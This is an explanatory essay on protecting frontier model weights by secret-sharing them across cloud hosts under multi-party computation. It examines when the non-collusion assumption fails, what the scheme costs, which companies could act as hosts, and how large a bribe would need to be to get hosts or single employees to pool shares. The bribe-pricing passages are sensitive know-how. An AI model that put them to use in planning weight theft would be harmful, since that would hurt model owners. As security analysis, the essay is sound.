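# Whether the non-collusion assumption can hold for frontier model weights

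## Secret-shared weights and what non-collusion means

The weights of an AI model are the numbers its developer produces by training it. A large language model has billions of them. Anyone who has the weights and a description of how to combine them can run the model, retrain it for other purposes and pass it on. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, takes enormous computing power and many skilled people, but the resulting weights fit on a few disks.

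Copying those disks leaves the originals in place, so the model owner (the developer that trained the model) may never notice. A stolen password stops working once the victim changes it, but nobody can disable stolen weights, because the thief needs nothing more from the owner to use them. Later models may make the stolen model less valuable.

One proposed defence is to ensure that no machine outside the owner's premises ever holds the complete weights. The owner splits each weight into random-looking pieces, called shares, and gives each piece to a different host, meaning an organisation that runs a server. The hosts then run the model together on the shares. This works only if the hosts do not combine their shares, a condition cryptographers call the non-collusion assumption. The mathematics defines exactly what the condition requires, but whether it can hold for a frontier model depends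 much more on companies, governments and hardware than on mathematics.

### One weight in two pieces

An owner can split a weight of 37 between two hosts using arithmetic modulo 100, which keeps only the last two digits. The owner draws a random number from 0 to 99, say 82, and sends it to host A. Host B gets 55, because 82 + 55 = 137, which becomes 37. Host A learns nothing about the weight from its number, because the owner drew it at random. Host B learns nothing from 55 either, because each possible weight matches exactly one value of A's number, and all those values were equally likely. For example, A would hold 45 if the weight were 0 and 44 if it were 99. No amount of computing power would let either host work out the weight from its own number, but anyone who sees both numbers can recover it by adding them modulo 100.

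Real systems do the same with a bigger modulus. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026), a compiler for running language models on two servers, uses a power of two as the modulus, after scaling fractions up and rounding them to whole numbers.

The hosts can do some arithmetic without talking to each other. To multiply the hidden weight by a public 3, A computes 3 × 82 = 246 and keeps the last two digits, 46, while B computes 3 × 55 = 165 and keeps 65. Their results add up to 111, which is also 3 × 37, so both give 11 when only the last two digits are kept. The hosts can also add two hidden numbers without talking to each other.

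The hosts have to exchange messages to multiply two hidden numbers. A language model constantly multiplies its weights by values that come from the user's prompt, which the hosts also hold only as shares. Suppose the hidden input is 4, split into shares of 91 at A and 13 at B. The product contains terms such as 82 × 13, which neither host can compute alone because A holds 82 and B holds 13. Protocols that let several parties compute on hidden data in this way are called multi-party computation, or MPC.

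Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe the standard method in their paper on *Comet*, a system for running language models under MPC. Before the run, a dealer picks two random numbers, say 20 and 7, and gives the hosts shares of both and of their product, 40 modulo 100. The hosts subtract their shares of 20 from their shares of the weight, and their shares of 7 from their shares of the input, and tell each other the results. Both now know that the weight minus 20 is 17 and that the input minus 7 is 97 (−3 modulo 100). This doesn't reveal the weight or the input, because neither host knows the 20 or the 7. The product of the weight and the input equals 40 + 17 × 7 + 97 × 20 + 17 × 97 modulo 100. The sum is 3,748, whose last two digits, 48, match those of 4 × 37. Each term is public, shared between the hosts, or a public number times a shared one, so each host can compute its share of the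 48 alone.

The dealer could also expose the weight by passing the 20 to either host, because anyone who knows the 20 and sees the 17 knows the weight. Yan and colleagues use a trusted third party as the dealer, and Ma and colleagues assume "a conceptual dealer". Alternatively, the hosts can generate these numbers together with heavier cryptography, or the owner can deal them, which reveals nothing new because the owner already knows the weights. If an outside firm deals them, the scheme depends on that firm's honesty too.

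### Thresholds and kinds of misbehaviour

Evans, Kolesnikov and Rosulek (2018), in the textbook *A Pragmatic Introduction to Secure Multi-Party Computation*, define secret sharing for any number of hosts. A scheme splits a secret into n shares so that any t of them are enough to recover it and any t − 1 reveal nothing about it, where t is the threshold. In the example with 82 and 55, both n and t are 2.

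When the pieces simply add up, as in the sharing shown above, the threshold is always the full number of hosts. Seo, Catak and colleagues (2026) point out in *Federated Inference* that all hosts but one can then collude and still learn nothing. However, any host can stop the service. In their system, if one party drops out, the computation ends without a result. Owners who want to survive an outage can choose a lower threshold. For example, they could write 37 as 12 + 45 + 80 and give host A the 12 and the 45, host B the 45 and the 80, and host C the 80 and the 12. Any two hosts would then hold all three pieces. Compared with splitting the weights between two hosts, adding the third makes the model harder to knock offline but gives a thief three pairs of hosts to try instead of one.

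Cryptographers also classify dishonest hosts by how they behave. A passive host, also called semi-honest or honest-but-curious, follows the protocol while trying to learn more than it should. A malicious host may do anything, including sending false values. Most of the work on language models assumes passive hosts. Ma and colleagues do so, with at most one of two servers corrupt, as do Yan and colleagues. *MPCACHE* (Zeng, Dong and colleagues, 2025), which treats the weights as proprietary and uses two-party and three-party protocols, makes the same assumption. *SecureRouter* (2026), which describes a system meant to hide both the data and the weights, also assumes that every party follows the protocol.

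A protocol built to withstand malicious hosts does not protect against collusion. Pooling shares is passive behaviour, since two hosts can run every step correctly and then exchange their shares. The textbook's definition includes this case, allowing for "several colluding corrupt parties pooling their views together". Li and Zhang (2026), in *Silent Guardians*, give a two-server protocol for decision trees (simple models that classify by a series of comparisons) that withstands a malicious server but still requires that the two servers do not collude. They also suggest using zero-knowledge proofs, which let servers show that they computed correctly without disclosing the data. These proofs would stop colluding servers from falsifying an answer, but not from reading the model.

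Hardware can also make collusion harder. An enclave is a protected area of a processor, meant to keep data secret even from the machine's operator. If the enclave works, a host that keeps its share there cannot simply read it out and send it to someone. Seo and colleagues note that the owner has to trust the manufacturer, and that enclaves are open to side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from traces such as timing.

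### The assumption, and four ways it can fail

Stated exactly, the assumption is that no threshold of hosts ever pools its shares. The "ever" matters a good deal. If someone copies the 82 this year and the 55 three years later, the sum is still 37, unless the owner has dealt fresh shares in between. "Pools" has to cover any event that brings a threshold of shares into one hand, and there are four quite different ways for that to happen:

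- **Agreement.** The hosts, or people inside them, decide to exchange shares, usually for money. This is collusion in the everyday sense, and it leaves each side holding evidence against the other.
- **Government order.** A state with power over enough of the hosts compels them to hand their shares to it. None of the hosts need want this.
- **Common-mode compromise.** One flaw, supplier or person opens several hosts at once, for example through firmware that all of them run. The hosts may never find out.
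- **Common control.** Hosts that look separate answer to the same owner, because of a takeover, say, or a hidden shareholding. No deal is necessary.

The security proofs treat all four the same way. The textbook definition of security against passive parties takes a set of corrupt parties and collects their inputs, their random choices and every message they receive. The protocol is secure if a simulator, a program given only the corrupt parties' own inputs and outputs, can produce something indistinguishable from that collection. This means the parties learned nothing new from the messages. The definition specifies which parties are corrupt but not why, so a host that took a bribe and a host that obeyed a court are both simply members of the corrupt set.

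Once the list of corrupted hosts reaches the threshold, the guarantee no longer protects the weights. The simulator receives those hosts' inputs, which are shares that add up to the weights, so the theorem still holds even though the thief has the model. The proofs establish that a thief needs a full threshold of hosts, which is very useful, but they don't show how hard it is to corrupt that many.

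### Why authors think the assumption is safe

The usual defence of the non-collusion assumption is short, even though much depends on it. Yan and colleagues write that, in practice, designers usually pick servers on different cloud platforms to meet the requirement. Li and Zhang call the assumption "inherent" to preserving privacy in two-server protocols of their kind, and say that every existing protocol of that kind they know of relies on it. They name Amazon's AWS and Microsoft's Azure as two providers unlikely to collude.

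Neighbouring fields make similar arguments for non-collusion. In federated learning, where many clients train one model without handing over their data, *Deduplication-while-Training* (2026) assigns one server to a public cloud and the other to an independent security organisation. *Combining Homomorphic Encryption and Differential Privacy in Federated Learning for Model Inspection* (2026) relies instead on regulation, because the large organisations running its servers face closer legal scrutiny than anonymous clients do. That paper does consider the alternative in an appendix, which drops the assumption and works through a server colluding with clients.

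*P²RAG* (2026), a paper on private document search, gives the fullest list of reasons to expect that parties won't collude, and it takes the list from 2011 work by Microsoft researchers. Collusion may be physically infeasible, too expensive, illegal, or against the parties' business interests, and attackers who break into separate systems may have no way to coordinate. These reasons are sensible, but nearly all of them concern whether the parties would agree to collude. The law can forbid two companies from swapping their shares of the weights, but it can also compel them to hand the shares over. Conflicting interests disappear once one company buys the other. The point about separate attackers assumes that a different attacker breaks into each system, but a single attacker could exploit a flaw that both systems have.

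Choosing AWS and Azure avoids common control for now, since the two have different owners, and it makes a corrupt deal between them awkward. It does little to protect against government orders, because both companies are American. Whether it helps against a common flaw depends on what hardware and software the two servers run. Evans and colleagues are more careful about this when discussing how to split a login key between two servers. They recommend different software stacks, so that one exploit does not compromise both, and different sub-organisations, to limit the damage an insider can do. According to *P²RAG*, the messaging service Signal takes a similar approach to hardware, using enclaves from different platforms in its recovery system to avoid depending on a single manufacturer.

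One share can also go to someone with a stake in the secret. Yan and colleagues mention that the user can act as one of the servers. This works well for protecting prompts but badly for protecting weights, since a user who wants the weights would start with one share. Seo and colleagues let the model's provider run a server, which is much better for protecting weights. If every share is needed to reconstruct them, nobody can do so without the provider's share. But the provider then has to take part in every query.

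Li and Zhang also argue that, because their two servers never exchange messages, an owner could place shares on two clouds without either knowing that the other is involved, which would make it hard for one to bribe the other. But this relies on homomorphic secret sharing, which handles only restricted kinds of computation. The systems for language models described above exchange intermediate results throughout, which is also why they are slow, so their hosts would know who their counterpart is. Even if the hosts were anonymous to each other, that would not protect against a government that can ask the owner, or against a flaw that both hosts share.

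*Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (2026), a paper on confidential use of cloud-hosted models, defends the assumption of passive behaviour on the grounds that providers have economic and reputational reasons to follow the protocol they deployed. That is plausible for deviations that customers could discover, but customers cannot observe two hosts exchanging shares outside the protocol.

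Ma and colleagues treat the weights as public by default and protect the client's prompt. Much more depends on the same non-collusion assumption when the secret is a frontier model. Far more people would want to steal the model than a prompt, and the shares of the weights stay the same from one query to the next, so parties who pool their shares once have the whole model permanently.

### What sharing leaves open

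Even if the hosts never collude, splitting the weights protects only the copy that the hosts run. The owner needed the complete weights to split them, and will normally keep them to train the next version or deal fresh shares. A thief will target the owner's network if it is easier to break into than two hosts. Sharing therefore makes most sense for an owner who can secure its own copy far better than it could secure a model in daily use.

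MPC on secret-shared weights conceals the computation, but users still receive the model's answers. Anyone who collects enough answers can train another model to imitate them. The imitation has different weights and may be much worse, but the thief gets it without approaching any host.

If a threshold of hosts agree, they can also run the model on prompts the owner never approved, without ever pooling their shares of the weights. An owner who supplies the random numbers for each multiplication can partly limit this, because, as Ma and colleagues stress, every run uses up fresh ones. Hosts can get around the limit by generating their own random numbers.

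## Which companies could host a share

Whether two hosts would keep their shares apart depends largely on who they are, and the resources MPC requires limit who they can be. Each host needs storage for its share, enough computing power to do its part of the work, and a fast connection to the other hosts.

Storing a share is the easy part of hosting it. A share takes up more space than the weight it hides because the modulus has to be large, but at eight bytes each, a trillion shares take up only 8 terabytes. That would fit in the memory of about 85 of the graphics cards that Ma and colleagues used in their tests. A host that holds two of the three shares of each weight would need twice as much.

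Computing power and the connection between hosts matter far more. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token takes another pass through the weights. Under MPC, the hosts have to exchange messages throughout each pass.

### What MPC costs today

In *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference*, Das, Azad and Saxena (2026) audited 62 systems that run language models on hidden data. The largest model run with full cryptographic protection had 0.34 billion parameters (weights) in 2022, 7 billion in 2023 and 13 billion in 2024. No one has run a larger one since, while ordinary public models have passed a trillion parameters.

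The 7-billion-parameter result came from PUMA, a three-host system whose 2023 paper reported "Secure inference of llama-7b in five minutes". PUMA generated roughly one token in that time. The table compares it with three later systems. The PUMA and SIGMA figures come from Das and colleagues, and the others come from the papers on each system.

| System | Model size | Hosts | Link | Data per token | Time per token | Conditions |
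|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUMA (2023) | 7 billion | 3 | 20 Gbit/s | 2.1 GB | 164 s | Each further token, after the prompt |
| SIGMA (2024) | 13 billion | 2 and a dealer | Local network | 19 GB | 38 s | Leaves out 419 GB of one-time keys |
| Comet (2025) | 7 billion | 2 or more | 5 Gbit/s | 41 GB | 92 s | Average over 16 tokens, with a 512-token prompt |
| FuseFSS (2026) | 8 billion | 2 and a dealer | Laboratory | Not reported | 10.6 s | Weights public; leaves out 160 GB of one-time keys |

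The figures in the second-to-last column don't give a reliable ranking. Das and colleagues checked all 1,891 pairs of systems in their audit and found only one pair whose published results were directly comparable. FuseFSS looks fastest, but its figures are for public weights. The paper reports that the method also works with secret-shared weights, though that would probably be slower.

Many of the other systems in the audit don't fit the problem either. In a typical two-party system, the client is one party and the company running the model is the other. Where these systems protect the model, they protect it from the client, while the company still has the complete weights.

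SIGMA and FuseFSS save time during a run by moving work to a dealer. Before each run, the dealer sends the hosts one-time keys that let them do comparisons and similar steps with much less communication. The dealer must therefore produce and deliver a lot of data in advance. For an 8-billion-parameter model and a 64-token input, the keys for a single FuseFSS run take up 160 gigabytes.

The amount of data that hosts exchange also varies a lot, and much of the variation comes from how they multiply by hidden weights. In the two-host method, the hosts tell each other a masked version of each weight, which is the weight minus a random number. If they repeat this for every token, a model with 7 billion weights at eight bytes each needs 56 gigabytes per token in each direction, or about 1.8 terabytes in total over 16 tokens. Yan and colleagues measured 2.07 terabytes when they ran PUMA as a baseline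 for Comet, which suggests that their hosts sent the masked weights again for each token. Comet cut this to 0.66 terabytes by predicting which parts of the model will output zero and skipping them. A trillion-parameter model would need 16 terabytes per token, counting both directions, if its hosts sent every masked weight again each time.

The weights stay the same from one token to the next, so the hosts can send the masked weights once and change only the random number that hides the input. Three hosts can avoid sending masked weights at all. If each host holds two of the three pieces of every weight and every input, as in the earlier split of 37 into 12, 45 and 80, then for any piece of a weight and any piece of an input, some host holds both. The hosts can therefore do all the multiplications separately and exchange only the results, which are far fewer than the weights. This is probably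 why PUMA's figure is so much lower.

The speed of the link between hosts still matters. In tests by Yan and colleagues, Comet took 7 minutes to produce the first token after a 512-token prompt at 5 gigabits per second, and 195 minutes at 100 megabits per second.

### Distance between hosts

Even a link with unlimited bandwidth would leave a delay, because the hosts often have to wait for each other's answers before continuing. Each such exchange is called a round. Ma and colleagues estimate the time for a pass as the sum of the computing time, the data transfer time, and the number of rounds multiplied by a message's round-trip time.

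The paper doesn't give the number of rounds, but it can be calculated from the results. BERT-large, a small language model with 24 layers, would take 8.45 seconds with a round trip of 0.5 milliseconds, and 23.39 seconds on a slower link with a round trip of 4 milliseconds. Subtracting the time spent computing and sending data, then dividing by the round trip time, gives about 2,230 rounds in both cases. The same calculation for BERT-base, which has 12 layers, gives about 1,115, so both models need about 93 rounds per layer.

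At that rate, a model with a hundred layers would need 9,300 rounds per token. Two hosts in the same city, with a one-millisecond round trip, would spend about 9 seconds per token waiting for each other. Hosts on opposite sides of the Atlantic, with a round trip of around 80 milliseconds, would spend more than 12 minutes. Protocols with fewer rounds could reduce the wait, but faster cables can't fix it. So an owner who wants speed has to put the hosts close together, where they are more likely to fall under the same government or share a building.

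### An estimate for a trillion parameters

Nobody has run a trillion-parameter model under MPC. Das and colleagues project the costs of existing methods to 70 billion and 405 billion parameters by assuming that cost grows as a fixed power of the number of parameters. That power is about 0.7 for SIGMA and 1 for PUMA, so doubling the number of parameters doubles PUMA's cost.

Extending the same curves to a trillion gives the following estimates:

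- **PUMA's method:** about 6.5 hours and 300 gigabytes per token.
- **SIGMA's method:** about 12 minutes and 350 gigabytes per token, plus around 9 terabytes of one-time keys.

At SIGMA's speed, a 500-token answer would take just over four days. The keys for one token would take up more space than a host's share of the model. If the owner deals the keys, which it might want to do to limit what the hosts can run, it would need over two hours to send each token's keys across the 9.4-gigabit link in the audit.

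These numbers are accurate to an order of magnitude at best. A curve fitted to SIGMA's times for models of up to 7 billion parameters predicts its time for the 13-billion model to within 7.7%, but a trillion-parameter model is 77 times larger than that. Better hardware would shorten the times. But the estimates assume, as 55 of the 62 systems do, that hosts follow the protocol, and protecting against hosts that cheat adds overhead.

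The estimate could also be too high because many very large models use only some of their weights for each token, a design called a mixture of experts. CryptoMoE, a private inference system from 2025, ran a model with 16.4 billion parameters, of which about 2.8 billion were active per token. If a trillion-parameter model had the same ratio, PUMA's method would take a little over an hour per token instead of 6.5. But the hosts would have to either do extra work to hide which experts they were using or let that information leak.

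### Who could do it

How many companies could host a share depends on how fast the owner wants the model to run. If the owner could wait four days for an answer, a host would need only a hundred or so graphics cards, some engineers and a good connection, which many universities and hosting companies could provide. It's hard to see who would want a frontier model that slow, except perhaps for a few very sensitive, very short jobs.

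Very few companies could host a share at commercial speed. Das and colleagues find that private inference on a 70-billion-parameter model is three to five orders of magnitude slower than ordinary inference. If an ordinary service needs 1,000 accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI models, each host would need about a million to make up even a thousandfold slowdown with extra hardware. Extra hardware also wouldn't shorten the rounds of communication between hosts.

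Few organisations could host a frontier model even without MPC. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) write in *From Models to Services* that most users rent access to large models because accelerators, data and engineering capacity are scarce. MPC hosts would have to come from the largest of the few organisations that can already run such models, because the hosts work in lockstep and a large host paired with a small one runs at the small one's pace.

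The obvious American candidates that rent computing to outsiders are Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Oracle and the specialist firm CoreWeave. Any exact list would be guesswork, because companies seldom publish how many accelerators they own. China also has large clouds, including Alibaba and Tencent, but an American developer is unlikely to send them a share.

Five companies make ten possible pairs. None of the five owns another, so all ten pairs appear to pass the test of having no common owner. Some pairs are weaker because one company could run its share on the other's machines. Microsoft, for example, has rented capacity from CoreWeave, and if it placed its share on those machines, CoreWeave would hold both shares. The owner of the weights would need a promise from each host about where its share physically runs, and a way to check.

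### Investors and rivals

Three of the five candidates, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, train their own language models, so they could use stolen weights themselves as well as sell them. A rival could run the model to learn from it, or train its own model on the answers, without showing the weights to anyone outside the company. It wouldn't need extra hardware, because running a model unprotected takes thousands of times less computation than hosting a share of it under MPC.

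If an owner ruled out every host that trains rival models, only one of the ten pairs would remain, Oracle and CoreWeave, and a three-host arrangement would be impossible. Both companies have large contracts to supply computing to OpenAI. If OpenAI were the owner, this might be reassuring, because both hosts would lose a major customer by stealing from it. If Anthropic were the owner, both hosts would depend on revenue from its competitor. CoreWeave has also taken investment from Nvidia, which sells accelerators to all five candidates. A shared investor gives companies a way to communicate and a common interest, though it doesn't control them as an owner does.

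The big cloud providers also invest in the laboratories whose models they would be guarding. Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have both invested in Anthropic. An investor loses money if the weights leak publicly, so it has a good reason to keep thieves out. But it loses much less if it keeps a private copy, and two investors in the same laboratory might each think they were entitled to one.

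Microsoft's Azure already sells access to OpenAI's models, and Amazon's and Google's clouds sell access to Anthropic's. The models run in those companies' data centres without being split between companies. Giving each cloud one share would protect the weights better only if the owner also withdrew the complete copies. Replacing those copies with a split version that takes minutes per token would mean giving up most of that business.

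### Reputation and cheaper protocols

Defenders of large hosts could fairly say that suspicion of them overlooks how much they have to lose. Amazon, Microsoft and Google keep secrets for a vast number of customers, and if one of them were caught stealing a model, it would put far more revenue at risk than the model was likely to bring in. They can also afford better security than a smaller firm.

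The losses a company would face if caught colluding give it a serious reason not to collude deliberately. They are a weaker deterrent to an employee who is offered a bribe, since the employee doesn't bear the company's losses. They also deter collusion only if someone might find out.

The owner doesn't need both hosts to be trustworthy. When recovering the weights takes both shares, one host's refusal is enough to protect them. This suggests choosing two hosts that would refuse for different reasons, such as a large cloud with a reputation to protect and a specialist that has no model of its own to improve. Six of the ten pairs fit this description, or five without the Microsoft and CoreWeave pair. Choosing this way is better than picking the two most famous companies, which would probably leave the owner with two rivals as hosts.

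More efficient protocols could also lengthen the list by letting smaller companies host a share, but protocols are improving slowly compared with the gap. Comet was 1.87 to 2.63 times as fast as earlier systems. Zeng and colleagues discarded stored information about unimportant earlier tokens, which let them generate each token 1.8 to 2.01 times as fast and cut the data sent by a factor of 3.39 to 8.37. FuseFSS was 1.24 to 1.50 times as fast as SIGMA on small models, but only 1.17 times as fast on the 8-billion-parameter model with 64 tokens. Even if the best of these speedups multiplied, which nobody has shown, the total would be about eightfold, compared with a gap of at least a thousandfold.

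However good the protocol, each host has to do roughly the work of running the model itself, on numbers larger than the original weights. More efficient MPC could eventually make hosting a share feasible for any company that can run a frontier model without MPC, but not for much smaller companies.

Some schemes look cheaper to run because they give up part of the protection. One system in the audit, FLUTE, reached 70 billion parameters by encrypting only part of the model. Others shuffle the data instead of hiding it cryptographically, and Das and colleagues cite a 2026 attack that recovered weights from such a scheme. Smaller companies might be able to afford these methods, but non-collusion does not protect the weights if one host can recover them alone.

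## What pooled shares are worth and what a bribe must cover

Anyone who wants to buy a threshold number of shares has to offer the hosts, or people who work for them, more than they expect to lose by selling. How much a buyer would offer depends on what it could do with the model before better models are available.

### What a thief gets

A developer's market value is a poor guide to what its model weights are worth. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, went public in November 2026 at $83 a share. That price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, counting stock it has yet to issue, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). But investors were also paying for models that Anthropic hasn't trained yet, its staff, its customers and $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments, while a thief would get only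 one model, which would start to become outdated immediately.

Training costs are a better guide, because a thief saves the cost of building the model. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion on computing for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. This is an outside estimate, because Anthropic doesn't disclose how it divides its computing between training and customers. The sum also covers failed experiments, work on other models and the staff's use of Claude. A rival laboratory half a year behind could therefore save about $6 billion at most by stealing one model, and probably a good deal less.

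Revenue gives a second estimate. Anthropic took in $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026. In the first half of the year, it kept 66 cents of each dollar after paying for serving customers, partner fees and marketing. At that rate, it kept about $3.7 billion a month in the third quarter. If a stolen copy let a rival capture 5% of that, the rival would gain about $190 million in the first month.

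The total gain depends on how fast the model's lead fades. If the monthly gain shrinks by a fifth each month, the total is five times the first month's gain, or about $0.9 billion. If it shrinks by a tenth, the total is ten times, or $1.9 billion. In *When One Leak Pays Forever* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a study of groups that jointly hold decryption keys, a penalty deters a leak only if it covers the discounted value of everything the leak unlocks. That value is the same kind of sum.

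The 5% and both rates of fading are guesses, and the evidence on fading is thin. Anthropic's revenue more than doubled from the first quarter of 2026 to the second, then grew 47% in the third. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), attributes the slowdown to a rough patch in which Anthropic's models compared less well with those of OpenAI and others. He also mentions customers' concerns about data retention and claims that demand dips in summer. If he is right, a lead can shrink within a few months. But revenue still grew by almost half during the rough patch, which suggests that customers leave more slowly than rankings change, though a thief would start without those customers.

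A thief also needs machines to run the model. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $2.38 billion serving customers, or about 15 cents per dollar of its $16.29 billion revenue. A thief who ran the model as efficiently would need about $150 million of computing to make $1 billion in sales. A large laboratory could easily buy that much, but a criminal group would struggle to do so without attracting attention.

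These numbers, and some guesswork, give the following ranges for four kinds of buyer.

| Buyer | What it gains | Rough prize | Main weakness of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival laboratory | Lower training costs, some new customers | $1–6 billion | Nobody knows how many customers a copy would win, or for how long |
| State | A model that its own companies can't match | $6 billion or more | No market price, and no clear upper limit |
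| Criminal group | Resale or extortion | Tens to hundreds of millions | No public record of such a sale |
| Host that trains its own models | The same as a rival | $1–6 billion, minus what it risks | Depends on the host's ties to the owner |

The figure for a state is the least reliable. A state that could build an equal model itself has no reason to pay much more than that would cost, except to get the model sooner. If it can't get the chips or the people, that limit doesn't apply, and the price depends on how badly it wants the model for intelligence work or weapons.

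A criminal group has less to gain directly. It could threaten to publish the weights unless the owner pays, but the owner has little reason to pay when it can't check that the thieves have deleted their copies. The group's only other option is to sell the weights to a state or a laboratory, but either could approach the hosts itself.

A host that already does business with the owner has more to lose than an outsider. Amazon and Google each hold stakes in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion at the offer price, according to The Tech Portal. If a public leak cut Anthropic's value by 7.5%, each would lose at least $7.5 billion, more than the whole prize in the table. Tom's Hardware also lists computing contracts with Anthropic worth at least $114.5 billion for Google and at least $110 billion for Amazon, which Anthropic can leave only if the supplier commits a serious breach and fails to fix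 it. Both companies also resell Claude, according to the Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*. But these losses deter a host only if the theft might be discovered.

### The cost-of-collusion model

In *TEE^BFT*, Shamis, Stephenson and Zhou (2025) offer a way to compare the value of pooled shares with what the colluders risk. They work for Subzero Labs, a blockchain company, so they have an interest in finding this kind of design safe. They study enclaves spread across several cloud providers and assume that a provider with physical access can extract the secrets from its own enclave. The protection then comes entirely from the providers' reluctance to collude, which makes the model easy to apply to hosts that hold shares.

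Suppose K providers have to join for the theft to work. They get caught with probability p, and each then loses F, which covers fines, lost business and damage to its reputation. If they get away with it, they split the prize equally. Each provider's expected gain is

(1 − p) × prize / K − p × F.

Setting this to zero and solving for the prize gives the smallest prize that makes joining worthwhile:

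K × p/(1 − p) × F.

If the prize is at least that large, it is an equilibrium for all the providers to join, meaning no provider would do better by backing out alone. If it is smaller, a provider that cares only about money will refuse.

Refusing is also an equilibrium, however large the prize. A provider that expects the others to refuse gains nothing by joining and still risks exposure when it approaches them. A large enough prize therefore makes collusion possible but not certain. Shamis and colleagues argue that if each provider has slightly imprecise information about the payoffs, they will collude whenever doing so is even slightly profitable. That seems too strong, since a provider that doubts its partners should want more than the break-even prize.

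For their baseline, they use K = 3, p = 0.15 and F = $135 billion. F is 7.5% of a company value of $1.8 trillion, and 7.5% is roughly the average fall in a company's share price after a security breach. They think a deliberate theft would cost a company more than the accidental breaches behind that average. The value of p comes from a 1991 estimate that price-fixing cartels have a 13% to 17% chance of being caught each year, though a cartel has to keep operating, while hosts need to pool their shares only once.

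With these inputs, p/(1 − p) is about 0.176, so each provider needs to expect a share of about $23.8 billion. For three providers, the prize has to reach about $71 billion. Shamis and colleagues assume that colluders could take only 6% of the value in the system before someone noticed and shut them out, so they divide the prize by 0.06. The system could therefore hold $1.19 trillion before stealing from it became worthwhile.

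### One theft takes everything

The 6% accounts for most of that result. Shamis and colleagues consider financial systems, where a thief profits by seeing trades before they happen. Someone with secret access to the whole stock market couldn't take its entire value at once, because only about 5% of it changes hands in a month. The thief has to stay hidden as trading continues, but traders who notice something odd will trade less, and engineers will eventually fix the flaw. The paper calls the total value the "stock" and the part that a thief can capture in time the "flow".

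With stolen weights, however, a thief with one copy gets everything at once, so the 6% must be replaced with 100%. The same three providers then secure about $71 billion instead of $1.19 trillion, and two hosts secure about $48 billion.

Even the $48 billion is generous, for two reasons. First, it keeps the chance of getting caught at 15%, although Shamis and colleagues assume that each provider adds its own risk of exposure, about 5.3% in their baseline. For two hosts, that makes the chance about 10% and the amount they secure $31 billion. Second, the formula assumes that colluders who get caught lose the prize, but with weights they may keep the money or the model. If they do, the smallest worthwhile prize is K × p × F, or about $40 billion for two hosts at 15%.

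These numbers are all still far above the $1–6 billion that the weights might be worth to a rival. On these assumptions, two of the largest cloud companies would have no financial reason to collude. But this conclusion depends heavily on p, the chance of getting caught. If p is 1%, a bribe to two hosts would have to cover only about $2.7 billion, which a rival laboratory might well pay.

The bribe needed also depends on the size of the hosts. A company worth $100 billion would lose $7.5 billion from the same 7.5% fall, so about $2.6 billion would be enough to bribe two such companies, even at a 15% chance of getting caught. If one giant and one company of that size hold the shares, the formula still gives $48 billion, because it assumes an equal split and the giant's half has to be enough to recruit it. But if the two agreed to an uneven split, $25 billion would be enough, with about $23.8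 billion for the giant and $1.3 billion for the smaller company. That is still a strong deterrent, and almost all of it comes from the giant. Where any two of three hosts can recover the weights, the buyer can leave the giant out. Shamis and colleagues prove a general version of this, in which the cheapest group to recruit is always the providers with the least to lose.

The owner could also pay the hosts enough that they wouldn't want to steal. In the model in *Rational Threshold Cryptosystems* (Yakira, Grayevsky and Asayag, 2019), share holders receive part of the system's total value as a reward for honesty, but colluders can take a larger part. If two hosts could get $2 billion by colluding, fees alone would have to total $2 billion to match it. Fees also do little against secret pooling, because hosts keep collecting them unless they are caught. The paper relies mainly on deposits that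 holders can forfeit.

### One employee at each host

So far, F has been a company's loss. For an employee who copies a share, F is instead the loss of a career, some savings and perhaps several years of freedom.

If F is $20 million per person and the chance of getting caught is still 15%, the formula gives 2 × 0.176 × $20 million, or about $7 million, for one employee at each host. If they keep the money even when caught, $6 million is enough. The table shows the smallest worthwhile prize for two hosts, assuming thieves who get caught lose it.

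| Chance of getting caught | Two companies worth $1.8 trillion each | Two companies worth $100 billion each | One employee at each host |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $67.5 billion | $3.8 billion | $10 million |
| 15% | $47.6 billion | $2.6 billion | $7.1 million |
| 5% | $14.2 billion | $0.8 billion | $2.1 million |
| 1% | $2.7 billion | $0.15 billion | $0.4 million |

Every buyer in the earlier table could afford the bribes in the last column. A rival laboratory that valued the weights at $1 billion could pay the two employees $7 million in total and keep more than 99% of the gain. If it offered them the full $1 billion, punishment alone would deter them only if each stood to lose about $2.8 billion, which no court could impose. If the personal loss F stayed at $20 million, the chance of getting caught would have to be about 96%.

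The $20 million is an assumption, and it is probably too high for many engineers. Under US law, each count of economic espionage, which means stealing trade secrets to benefit a foreign government, carries up to 15 years in prison and a $5 million fine, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer convicted of stealing AI secrets for Chinese companies* (2026). Actual sentences can be far shorter. California Insider reported that an engineer got 46 months for stealing missile-detection secrets. Someone earning $500,000 a year would lose about $1.9 million in pay over that time, and perhaps another $10 million if nobody hired them at a similar salary for the next 20 years. Using that total of about $12 million as F lowers the price for two people to about $4.2 million.

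These calculations treat a 15% chance of losing $20 million as equivalent to a certain loss of $3 million. Most people fear prison more than this implies, and many would refuse any sum because they think stealing is wrong. Both facts raise the bribe needed to recruit a typical employee. But the buyer will look for the person with access who has the least to lose, perhaps someone in debt or someone who has already decided to leave.

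### Bribes and thefts on record

The best-documented recent bribery case involves the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, which hired the American company TaskUs to answer customers' questions from an office in Indore, India. Fortune (2025) reported that low wages made the agents there susceptible to bribes. Cryptonewz's *Coinbase Data Hack Suspect Named* reports that customers who are suing allege that thieves paid agents $200 for each photo of a customer's details on a screen. The customers estimate that the bribes totaled at least $500,000, equal to the combined annual pay of more than 100 agents. Coinspeaker's *Coinbase Data Breach* reports that the theft exposed the data of more than 69,000 users and did an estimated $400 million in damage.

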